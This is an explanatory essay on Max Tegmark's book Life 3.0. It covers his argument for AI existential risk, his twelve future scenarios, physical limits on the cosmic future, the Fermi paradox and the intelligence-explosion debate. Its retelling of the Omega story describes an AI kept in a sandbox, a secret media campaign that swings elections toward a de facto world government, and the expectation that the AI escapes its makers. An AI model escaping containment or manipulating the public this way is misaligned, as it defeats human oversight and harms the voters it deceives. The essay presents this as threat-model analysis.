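# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 and existential risk from AI as a long-run priority: the argument and its reception

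## The book, its author and its central claim

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Knopf published in the United States on 29 August 2017. It is about what happens to life, on Earth and eventually far beyond it, if people build machines that think better than they do. Tegmark (2017) argues that such machines could arrive within decades, and that people's decisions about them may determine whether life flourishes for billions of years or ends early.

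Tegmark, who was born in Stockholm in 1967, is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information, and much of that work drew precise numbers about the universe out of maps of galaxies and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In an earlier book, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), he ranged over multiple universes and Platonic philosophy. Several reviewers found it too speculative, as the science journalist Dan Falk recalled in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*. During the 2010s Tegmark moved into AI research. He explained the move in an interview that appeared as Davey's *Transcript* (2017): since his teens he had thought the universe and the mind the two greatest mysteries in science, and he believed that people have to understand a powerful tool before they can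 trust it. (The interviewer, Ariel Conn, worked for Tegmark's own institute, so the questions were friendly ones.)

That institute is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded in 2014. It held its launch event at MIT in May of that year, according to the institute's *Our history*. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, listed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of five founding members. Volunteers ran the institute at first, but it now has a full-time staff. It has organised conferences, a 2015 open letter on AI research and a grant programme. Tegmark is its chair, and Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive, according to the institute's *Our people*. When Tegmark wrote that the world should spend more on making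 AI safe, he was leading an organisation that raised and gave out money for that purpose. His role explains why parts of the book read like an invitation to join a cause, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life very broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. On this view, living things copy information. When a bacterium duplicates its DNA, it makes no new atoms but arranges other atoms in the same pattern. Tegmark calls the body "hardware" and the knowledge and rules that govern behaviour "software", and he classifies life by how much of each it can design for itself. The scheme appears in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract from the book published in Scientific American.

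Bacteria are Tegmark's example of Life 1.0, which evolves both its body and its behaviour. Many bacteria have a sugar sensor and swim with flagella, which work like tiny propellers. If the sensor detects less sugar than a couple of seconds ago, the bacterium reverses its flagella and changes direction. Natural selection produced this rule over many generations, just as it produced the flagella, and the rule is encoded in the bacterium's DNA rather than learned.

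Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still supplies the body, but people learn most of their behaviour after birth and can choose some of it, such as whether to study French or Spanish. A girl who learns she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once, whereas bacteria repeatedly exposed to an antibiotic may need many generations to become resistant. Tegmark estimates that human DNA stores about a gigabyte and the connections in an adult brain about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times more, so no baby could be born speaking English.

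Life 3.0 would design its body as well as its behaviour. None exists yet, but Tegmark has in mind an AI that can redesign both its own programs and the machines they run on. He admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. For example, mice might count as 1.1, and humans with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1. Life 1.0 appeared about four billion years ago and Life 2.0 about a hundred thousand years ago, and he reports that many researchers think Life 3.0 could come within the next century.

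This classification includes a value judgement. Tegmark calls the third stage a "final upgrade" and says it would let the universe fulfil its potential and "wake up fully". Someone who sees no loss in a universe that stays mostly lifeless could accept every biological fact in the scheme without caring much whether the third stage arrives.

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whatever the intelligent thing is made of. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Tegmark's own wording is a little stricter. The study guide SuperSummary quotes his definition of the human-level kind as the ability to accomplish "any goal at least as well as humans". It follows, as he pointed out in a TED talk whose transcript Amara hosts, that people who say there will always be jobs humans do better are really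 predicting that AGI will never come. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second part matters here because several of the bad futures in the book leave people alive.

### The claim in four steps

Tegmark's argument starts from physics. He told Conn that intelligence is a certain kind of information processing that elementary particles carry out as they move around, and that no law of physics rules out machines more intelligent than humans in every way. Intelligence depends on the pattern of the particles rather than the material. This modest premise counters the belief that brains contain some special ingredient no machine could have. It does not show that engineers will succeed, since physics permits many things that nobody will ever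 build.

The second step is about timing. Tegmark described leading AI researchers as in total disagreement, with some expecting superhuman AI within decades and others only after centuries or never. In a poll at a conference that his institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the median guess was some decades. He himself thought arrival within decades "not at all implausible". He asked readers who put the chance at 1% whether they have home insurance, since a house fire is less likely than that and people still pay to cover it. If a small probability is enough, the argument depends almost entirely on how much is at stake rather than on the forecast.

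The third step in the argument concerns control. If machines outthink people at everything, whoever directs the machines may decide what happens next, and if nobody can direct them, the machines may decide. The book opens with a short story in which one company's AI ends up running the planet on its makers' behalf. Much therefore depends on goal alignment, which means making an AI system learn, adopt and keep the goals its makers intend. Tegmark thinks all three parts are unsolved, and he worries especially about the last. He fears that a machine could lose interest in helping people as it gets smarter, as children lose interest in Lego when they grow up. Even a perfect method would not settle whose goals to give the machine. This is the hardest of the four steps to accept, because it requires early control to last. A ruler who fell after two centuries might have done great harm or good,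 but would not have determined the long-run future.

The last part of Tegmark's argument concerns the scale of that future and what to do about it. He counts over a billion habitable planets in this galaxy and about a hundred billion other galaxies, with no good evidence so far that anyone lives there. If life from Earth could spread that far and last for billions of years, the present "might be the most significant place in time" in cosmic history. His reasons for preparing now are more practical. People learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher and the seat belt, but that method fails with a technology whose first big accident could be the last. The research may also take 30 years, so it should start now even if nobody needs the answers until then.

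The point about lead times holds even for a reader who cares only about people alive today, since they too would die in an extinction. The billions of years matter in deciding how much priority this work should have over other uses of money and talent.

### The 2014 article

Tegmark had published most of this argument three years before the book, in a 2014 newspaper article with the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The Independent published it as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Hawking's name in the headline, and the Huffington Post carried another version. The four scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

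They began with near-term concerns, first autonomous weapons and then economic upheaval. Looking further ahead, they wrote that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than those in a human brain, and that machines able to improve their own design could set off explosive change. In their view, the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

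The article's best-remembered comparison is to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply that the aliens should call when they get here and that the lights will be on, but the article argued that the world was treating AI in more or less this way. It said there was little serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, one of them Tegmark's.

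The comparison is effective at shaming people out of waiting, but it is weaker as an argument. The aliens have announced when they will arrive, while AI researchers disagreed about the date. The aliens will come whatever anyone does, so the story leaves out the option of not building AI. The article also lacked the book's cosmic scale. It described success in creating AI as potentially the biggest event in human history, and the last, but did not mention billions of years or other galaxies. Hawking's endorsement of *Life 3.0*, which Penguin Random House still prints, repeats the closing line of the article's Huffington Post version almost word for word.

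### Twelve outcomes

Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes in a chapter on the next 10,000 years. The table follows Conn's (2017) summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. "Uploads" are human minds that run as software, and "cyborgs" are part human and part machine.

| Outcome | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because property rights hold. |
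| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and live in peace on a guaranteed income. |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone from building another, and technology stalls for good. |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI looks after human happiness and hides so well that many doubt it exists. |
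| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents, for good or ill. |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans. |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children. |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence. |
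| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means, such as nuclear war, before it builds superintelligence. |

Tegmark recommends none of these futures. He told Conn that he did not claim to have the answer, "nor should I". When a student comes to him for career advice, he asks where she hopes to be in 20 years, because a list of the accidents and diseases she might suffer would not help her plan. He thinks that societies, influenced by gloomy films, plan by listing dangers in this way, so he offers futures for people to debate, each with attractions and drawbacks. People also disagree about values, and he does not think that "tech nerds like myself" should choose for everyone. In the Descendants scenario, for example, humanity ends, which on a plain reading makes it an existential catastrophe,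 but a reader who cares mainly that thinking, feeling beings carry on might call it a success. Tegmark adds the condition that the successors must be conscious, since otherwise nobody would be there to experience anything.

The book spent two weeks on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list in 2017, and Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018. The general press mostly liked it, with reservations about how much was guesswork. Kirkus Reviews called it "expert but often wildly speculative" and found its answers to mass unemployment a stretch, while Falk thought it much more grounded than *Our Mathematical Universe*. Frank Rose made the sharpest complaint in *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), his review for the *Wall Street Journal*. He admired the explanations but objected that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his scenarios, which makes the exercise seem "divorced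 from reality", and then sends readers to debate them on a website full of promotion for the book. Rose is half right. Tegmark's claim requires only that the twelve scenarios differ enormously in value and that present choices affect which one comes about, not that any of them is likely. But he gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much effort any of them deserves. Publishers Weekly (2017) objected that Tegmark calls for strong controls on AI while admitting that controlling something so powerful would be almost impossible.

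One way out of that difficulty is to start work on control very early, as Tegmark urged in 2017. The other, which he has since come to favour, is not to build such an AI. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that in Lisbon in November 2024 he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and argued for "tool AI", systems that solve real problems and stay under human control. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he described superintelligent AI as a new species, because it could keep its complexity and copy itself. That is very nearly the book's definition of life, but he now asks why humans should agree to stop being in charge at all. None of the book's twelve outcomes quite describes the future he recommends today. People ban the research only in the outcome called "1984", where it takes an Orwellian state to impose the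 ban.

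## How large the future of life could be: the argument from physics

Tegmark's claim about the stakes depends on how much life could do with the universe if it survived. A chapter of *Life 3.0* covers this cosmic endowment, the matter, energy and space that life from Earth could in principle reach and use. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from the book in Discover magazine, Tegmark argues that the very long term is in some ways easier to analyse than the short term. Nobody knows what engineers will build next, but physicists can already work out the limits that the laws of physics place on any technology.

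Tegmark reasons that a civilisation with perfect technology would need only one raw material, matter made of atoms, because it could rearrange the atoms into whatever it wanted, from houses to new forms of life. Once it was using all its matter as efficiently as physics allows, it could do more only by getting more matter, which would require expanding into space. The size of the endowment therefore depends on how much each kilogram can yield and how many kilograms are within reach.

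### Energy from a kilogram of matter

Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy E in a mass m, where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. One kilogram therefore holds (3×10⁸)², or 9×10¹⁶, joules. Burning a kilogram of diesel releases about 0.00000005% of that, or 45 million joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen, as the Sun does, releases about 0.7%, or 6.3×10¹⁴ joules, roughly 14 million times as much.

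The table compares several ways of getting energy from a kilogram of matter. Most of the percentages are Tegmark's, but the 5.7% for a black hole is the philosopher Toby Ord's. The last column assumes that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, the figure in Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a paper on what spacefaring civilisations could achieve.

| What happens to the kilogram | Share of mass released | Energy in joules | How long it would power humanity |
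| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone digests it as a candy bar | 0.00000001% | 9×10⁶ | Less than a millionth of a second |
| It burns as diesel | 0.00000005% | 4.5×10⁷ | 4 millionths of a second |
| It splits as uranium in a reactor | 0.08% | 7.2×10¹³ | 6 seconds |
| It fuses as hydrogen | 0.7% | 6.3×10¹⁴ | 52 seconds |
| It falls towards a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 5.1×10¹⁵ | 7 minutes |
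| It falls towards a black hole spinning at the maximum rate | 42% | 3.8×10¹⁶ | 52 minutes |
| All of it turns into energy | 100% | 9×10¹⁶ | 2 hours |

The black-hole schemes rely on a natural process in which gas swirls around a black hole in a disc and speeds up as it falls inward. Collisions turn this motion into heat, and the hot gas shines brightly before it enters the black hole. A civilisation could capture this light by surrounding the black hole with collectors at a safe distance. A spinning black hole yields more energy because gas can circle closer to it, and so fall further, before plunging in.

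Tegmark considers two even more efficient ways to get energy from matter. Stephen Hawking suggested feeding matter to a black hole and collecting the radiation it gives off as it evaporates, but this process would be hard to make fast enough to be useful. Tegmark's own idea is a "sphalerizer", which would squeeze matter until it reached a couple of quadrillion degrees. At that temperature, theory predicts a process that turns quarks, the constituents of atomic nuclei, into lighter particles and releases nearly all their energy. No experiment had observed this process when he wrote, so the sphalerizer is the most speculative of his power plants.

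A star offers far more energy than humanity uses, even without such machines. The Sun gives off about 4×10²⁶ watts and humanity uses 12 trillion, so the Sun emits as much energy in one second as people use in about a million years. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed capturing all of the Sun's output with a shell of habitats around it, now known as a Dyson sphere. At the distance of Earth's orbit, the shell would have about 500 million times the surface area of Earth, though Tegmark concedes that today's humans would find life there disorienting at best.

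Even a perfect Dyson sphere would collect only about 0.08% of the Sun's mass as energy, because the Sun will leave its normal life as a star after fusing only about a tenth of its hydrogen. The same matter would yield about 500 times as much energy around a fast-spinning black hole.

(Some of Tegmark's illustrations are rougher than his percentages. He says that a teaspoon of anti-water, mixed with ordinary water, would meet the world's energy needs for about seven minutes. At 12 trillion watts it would last little more than one. Errors of this size hardly matter in an argument about factors of billions.)

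### Computation

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Tegmark takes his figures from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which Seth Lloyd, a quantum computing researcher at MIT, worked out the best possible performance of a one-kilogram laptop.

To carry out a logical step, such as flipping a 0 to a 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to a distinguishable one. According to quantum mechanics, this takes at least πħ/2E, where E is the computer's average energy and ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ steps a second. If all 9×10¹⁶ joules in a kilogram of matter go into computing, the limit is about 5.4×10⁵⁰ steps a second. Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly.

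Tegmark notes that this is about 10³⁶ times faster than the computer he was typing on, and that we will reach that speed in a couple of centuries if computing power keeps doubling every couple of years. His arithmetic is right, since 10³⁶ is about 120 doublings. But Lloyd saw no particular reason for the doubling to continue, calling it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and he warned that nobody may ever reach the limit. In a real laptop, almost all the energy is in the mass of the particles and isn't used for computing. A less extreme machine, which stored one bit on each atom, could perform about 5×10⁴⁰ steps a second, which is one ten-billionth of the limit but still far faster than any existing computer.

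A civilisation might get more computation from the same energy by waiting. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the radiation that fills space could be at a trillionth of its current temperature, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may not work reliably in such cold, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

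### How far life could spread

For travel between stars, Tegmark starts from a 1984 design by the physicist Robert Forward, in which a giant solar-powered laser pushes a spacecraft by shining on a very light mirrored sail. Forward calculated that people could reach Alpha Centauri, four light years away, in 40 years. Tegmark thinks superintelligent AI would make this much easier, because the spacecraft could carry a robot instead of people. The robot would land on an asteroid or planet, build an antenna and receive further instructions from home. It would then build lasers and launch more robots. If each hop of ten light years took 20 years of travel and 10 years of building, the settled region would grow at a third of the speed of light.

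The expansion of the universe limits how far this process could go. Gravity holds our galaxy and its few dozen neighbours together in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the limit at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away, whereas the observable universe extends to 46.4 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within reach, even at the speed of light. That leaves about 20 billion galaxies, far fewer than the hundred billion or more that Tegmark mentions when he describes the size of the universe.

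Slower travel sharply reduces the number of reachable galaxies, which again varies with the cube of the radius. At a third of the speed of light, the reachable radius shrinks to a third and the number of galaxies to a twenty-seventh, or about 740 million. At a tenth, the number is 20 million. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, a civilisation might never leave the Milky Way.

Delay matters much less. About three galaxies a year pass out of reach for good, which is one part in five billion of the reachable total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. The Local Group would be all that was left only after some 150 billion years. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful start by one part in five billion. So the physics gives no reason to hurry into space. If the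 next few decades are decisive, it must be because something could go permanently wrong in them.

These distances depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeping a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. If dark energy grew denser instead, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. Ord wrote that the measurements fitted a constant density but could not yet exclude the alternatives.

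### Whether anyone else is out there

Tegmark thinks we are probably the only advanced civilisation in the observable universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) summarise his argument in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Nobody knows how far apart civilisations typically arise, so Tegmark treats every power of ten as equally likely. A typical distance between 10²² and 10²³ metres is therefore as likely as one between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. We have found no sign of anyone else in our galaxy, which makes distances below about 10²¹ metres unlikely. The edge of the observable universe is about 10²⁷ metres away. Only six powers of ten lie between those two distances and many more lie beyond that edge, so our nearest neighbours are probably beyond it too.

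This argument works only if the range of possible distances is enormous. If it runs from 10²¹ to 10⁸¹ metres, six of the sixty powers of ten fall inside the observable universe, so the chance of other intelligent life there is 10%. If the range stops at 10³³ metres, the chance is 50%. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how uncertain he assumes we are about the distance.

Being alone in the universe would raise the stakes, because our extinction could leave it permanently lifeless. If there were many civilisations, others could carry on after ours died out, and distant galaxies might come to hold life without any help from Earth. Tegmark writes that a universe that had never become aware of itself would have been "merely a gigantic waste of space".

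One reviewer, quoted on the review site Book Marks, did "not accept Tegmark's argument about our likely uniqueness", but still liked the idea of intelligence from Earth spreading through the galaxy and hoped for peaceful encounters with other supercivilisations. On that view, humanity would share the universe's resources with others, so the loss of humanity's part would be a smaller loss to the future of life.

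Sandberg and his co-authors, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, came fairly close to Tegmark's conclusion by a more careful method. Their subject was the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

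N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. fl is the fraction of those planets where life begins, fi is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and fc is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

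People usually use a single best guess for each factor, and the paper uses a made-up example to show why this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, and multiplying nine of those averages gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and almost no chance of having none. But when the researchers drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. A few low values can make the product tiny, and a calculation that uses only best guesses leaves out that possibility.

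The real uncertainties are far larger. Astronomers know the first few factors in the equation fairly well, but Sandberg and his co-authors argue that estimates of how often life begins could reasonably span 200 powers of ten. With that range, the average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They found a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used the spread of published guesses instead of their own judgement, the chances fell to 30% and 10%.

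They then accounted for the fact that we have detected no aliens. Finding nobody around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 38% only to 39%. If civilisations tend to settle whole galaxies, so that someone should have reached us by now, the figure rises to 85%. The higher figure therefore depends heavily on how aliens behave, and we know nothing about that. In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg described the result as a statement about knowledge rather than a measurement, and called it "armchair astrobiology".

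I find no such modesty needed for a weaker conclusion, that an empty sky should not surprise anyone.

The paper gives a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even with every factor except the origin of life set to its most optimistic published value.

Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes a related problem for people who expect to find other civilisations, based on the ratio between the rate at which civilisations appear and the rate at which they die out. If the ratio is tiny, the galaxy is empty. If it is well above one, civilisations occupy nearly every suitable place, and we should have noticed them. A search has a good chance of success only if the ratio falls in the narrow range between.

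Sandberg and his co-authors disagree with those who take the silence as a sign that civilisations destroy themselves. In their model, the silence greatly lowers the estimate of how often life begins but at most roughly halves the median estimate of how long civilisations last. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) offers a gloomier possibility, that several civilisations exist but die out within about 100,000 years, too soon to find one another. However, that analysis assumes that every Earth-like habitable planet eventually produces intelligent life, and nobody knows whether this is true.

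### A universe that is filling up

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors drew a very different conclusion from the same lack of visible aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) begins with the puzzle of why humans appeared so soon. If evolution has to get through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of finishing within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilisations ought to arise much later than ours.

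Hanson and his co-authors suggest that there is a deadline for new civilisations to appear, because those they call "grabby" expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent newcomers from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before grabby civilisations filled the space.

Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that we appeared at a typical time. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilisations. Civilisations that expanded slowly would cover large patches of our sky, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light, which is the speed in Tegmark's example, are therefore hard to reconcile with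 the empty sky.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates from simulations that expansionist, or "grabby", alien civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable, and other civilisations would fill most of the rest whatever happened on Earth. Humanity's possible share would still be vast, but the universe would contain life even if that share were lost.

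The model relies heavily on a single observation, the date at which humanity appeared, and its estimate of expansion speed requires grabby civilisations to be easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges that requirement, arguing that machines could spread through space without producing obvious signs. Hanson and his co-authors also allow for this possibility, and say that in that case current data could not determine the speed.

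Their model also implies that the better our chances of finding neighbours, the worse the prospects for humanity's future. To expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we have to assume that fewer than about one in ten thousand becomes grabby. Humanity is quiet so far, so those odds would apply to us.

### Whether life will spread, and whether it should

Physics sets an upper limit on the resources available to future life. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used resources on this scale to estimate how many future lives are possible. But Ord thinks it very unclear whether any civilisation could come close to using all these resources. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. A spacecraft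 travelling between galaxies would also have to keep working for millions of years and then slow down on arrival.

A critic in New Left Review complained that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limits on ambition. This is a good objection to reading the chapter as a forecast. The chapter's energy and computing figures are upper limits, and they would be the same whether life's chance of getting anywhere near them were one in two or one in a trillion.

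The figures also don't show who would benefit. Tegmark says a superintelligent AI could easily bring humans to a newly settled galaxy, but only if people had succeeded in giving it that goal. Publishers Weekly observed that the "awe-inspiring" life in his account could flourish even if humans did not survive. The same energy could support miserable lives as easily as happy ones. Hanson and his co-authors, whose model is about expansion, remark that it may be desirable for our descendants not to expand at all. Ord says that over billions of years, a civilisation's values might drift so far that it would be more natural to say something else had replaced it. He is unsure whether that would usually be for the better or the worse.

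## Why the next few decades might be decisive: the intelligence explosion argument

There is no physical reason to hurry into space, so Tegmark bases the case for treating the coming decades as decisive on an argument that the British mathematician Irving Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid growth in AI ability, caused by AI systems improving AI systems, an "intelligence explosion", and *Life 3.0* opens with a short story about one.

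### The story of the Omega team

The story, which Nautilus also published as *The Last Invention of Man*, follows the Omega team, a secretive group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus, which still lags far behind people in social skills and much else. They have concentrated on making it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems because they believe a machine that can improve itself will soon teach itself everything else. Tegmark gives exact times for the early stages and vaguer times for the later ones.

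| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The team starts Prometheus, which programs AI slightly worse than they do but vastly faster. |
| 10 a.m. | Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself and is still below human level. |
| 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks. |
| Friday night | Version 10.0 starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. It can do about half of the kinds of task on offer. |
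| Sunday night | The team watches the first animated film that Prometheus has made. |
| After three months | A media company selling its films and series takes in over $100 million a day. |
| Within a year | The company adds free news channels all over the world. |
| After about two years | The channels, which viewers now trust, begin to push a political agenda. |
| Later, with no date given | Parties that back the agenda win election after election, and an alliance of the team's companies becomes in effect a world government. |

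The team could have gone faster, but it is afraid of losing control. It keeps Prometheus off the internet. Software written by Prometheus runs inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer with one input and one output, whose memory the team wipes after every task. The team gives up the hugely profitable computer game market because a game needs full access to the player's machine. It also refuses to let Prometheus control robot factories. Instead, it hires scientists and engineers around the world and gives them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Developing better computer hardware this way takes two years. So even in Tegmark's fastest scenario, only the software improves within hours, and anything that people have to build still takes years.

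The political agenda includes democracy, free trade, open borders, and cuts to taxes and military spending. Its hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power, but most voters see their lives improving and support it. The story ends before readers learn what the team wants to do with the planet. Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, notes that Tegmark expects Prometheus to escape its makers' control sooner or later.

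### What Tegmark asserts

Tegmark does not present the story as a forecast. He ends it by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen and whether they would want it to. His own position is easiest to see in the page-numbered quotations in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, a long and hostile review by Robin Hanson, the economist behind the model of "grabby" aliens. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive gain in ability.)

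According to those quotations, Tegmark's explosion scenarios share a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days rather than decades, and a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls Earth. He says there is "a major controversy" about whether either is likely, and he devotes the rest of the chapter to slower takeoffs, multipolar outcomes in which several parties share power, and cyborgs and uploads. To people who are sure that a particular outcome won't happen, he replies that it is wise to be humble and "acknowledge how little we know". That is a fair answer to someone who rules out an explosion, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

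Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found, and he doubts that several superintelligences would stay in balance for long. But his argument is conditional. Intelligence does not depend on its material, so machines can have it. Once machines can design AI, they can take over the work of improving it, and progress may become very fast. If it does, the leader may get too far ahead for anyone to catch, in which case people may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

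### Whether a machine needs a body

Tegmark uses two results from computing to argue that the same computation can run on very different hardware. First, engineers can build a circuit that turns any given inputs into any given outputs using only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Second, Alan Turing argued that any computer able to perform a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other computer, given unlimited time and memory. Tegmark adds that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection".

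Impett accepts the theory but denies that this last part follows from it. He writes in New Left Review that universal computation and disembodiment have nothing to do with each other. Many AI researchers who accept Turing's result would still doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching anything. He is right about the logic, since Turing's result implies that a computer could run the program for a mind if somebody supplied it, but leaves open how anyone would find that program. How much a machine can learn from text is an empirical question, and systems trained mostly on text have since learned far more than this objection would suggest.

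The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had raised a different worry about bodies in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave ten months before *Life 3.0* came out. He was criticizing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which makes a case similar to Tegmark's. Cegłowski said that an AI on a server would have to talk people into doing things for it, and that even Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, pointed out that humans are much easier to persuade than cats. Software with an internet connection can trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and hire people. Prometheus acts on the world this way, through thousands of employees who have never heard of it.

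### How fast self-improvement would be

Tegmark compares AI's growing ability to a rising sea. The sea reaches its critical level when machines can design AI, because they then improve themselves instead of relying on people to do it.

How much changes at that level depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose an AI's ability is y and grows at the rate

dy/dt = k·yᵖ

where k sets the pace and p measures how much present ability helps in gaining more. If p is 0, ability rises in a straight line, as it might if the same human researchers did all the work. If p is 1, it grows like compound interest. If p is greater than 1, the equation gives infinite ability after a finite time, which in reality means growth up to some physical limit. If p lies between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

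The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an explosion in a 2008 debate with Hanson, which MIRI collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He thought that a machine improving itself should either run out of improvements quickly or take off, because anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. This seems too strong. Steady exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, but at any value between 0 and 1 the machine keeps improving, only slower than exponentially. The equation also doesn't fix the timescale. With p equal to 2, a machine that starts by improving at 10% an hour reaches the explosion in ten hours, but one that starts at 10% a year takes ten years, so a machine could cross Tegmark's threshold without producing his fast takeoff.

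Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to be fast. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which he said "lightly suggests" that a few final changes to a mind can make an enormous difference.

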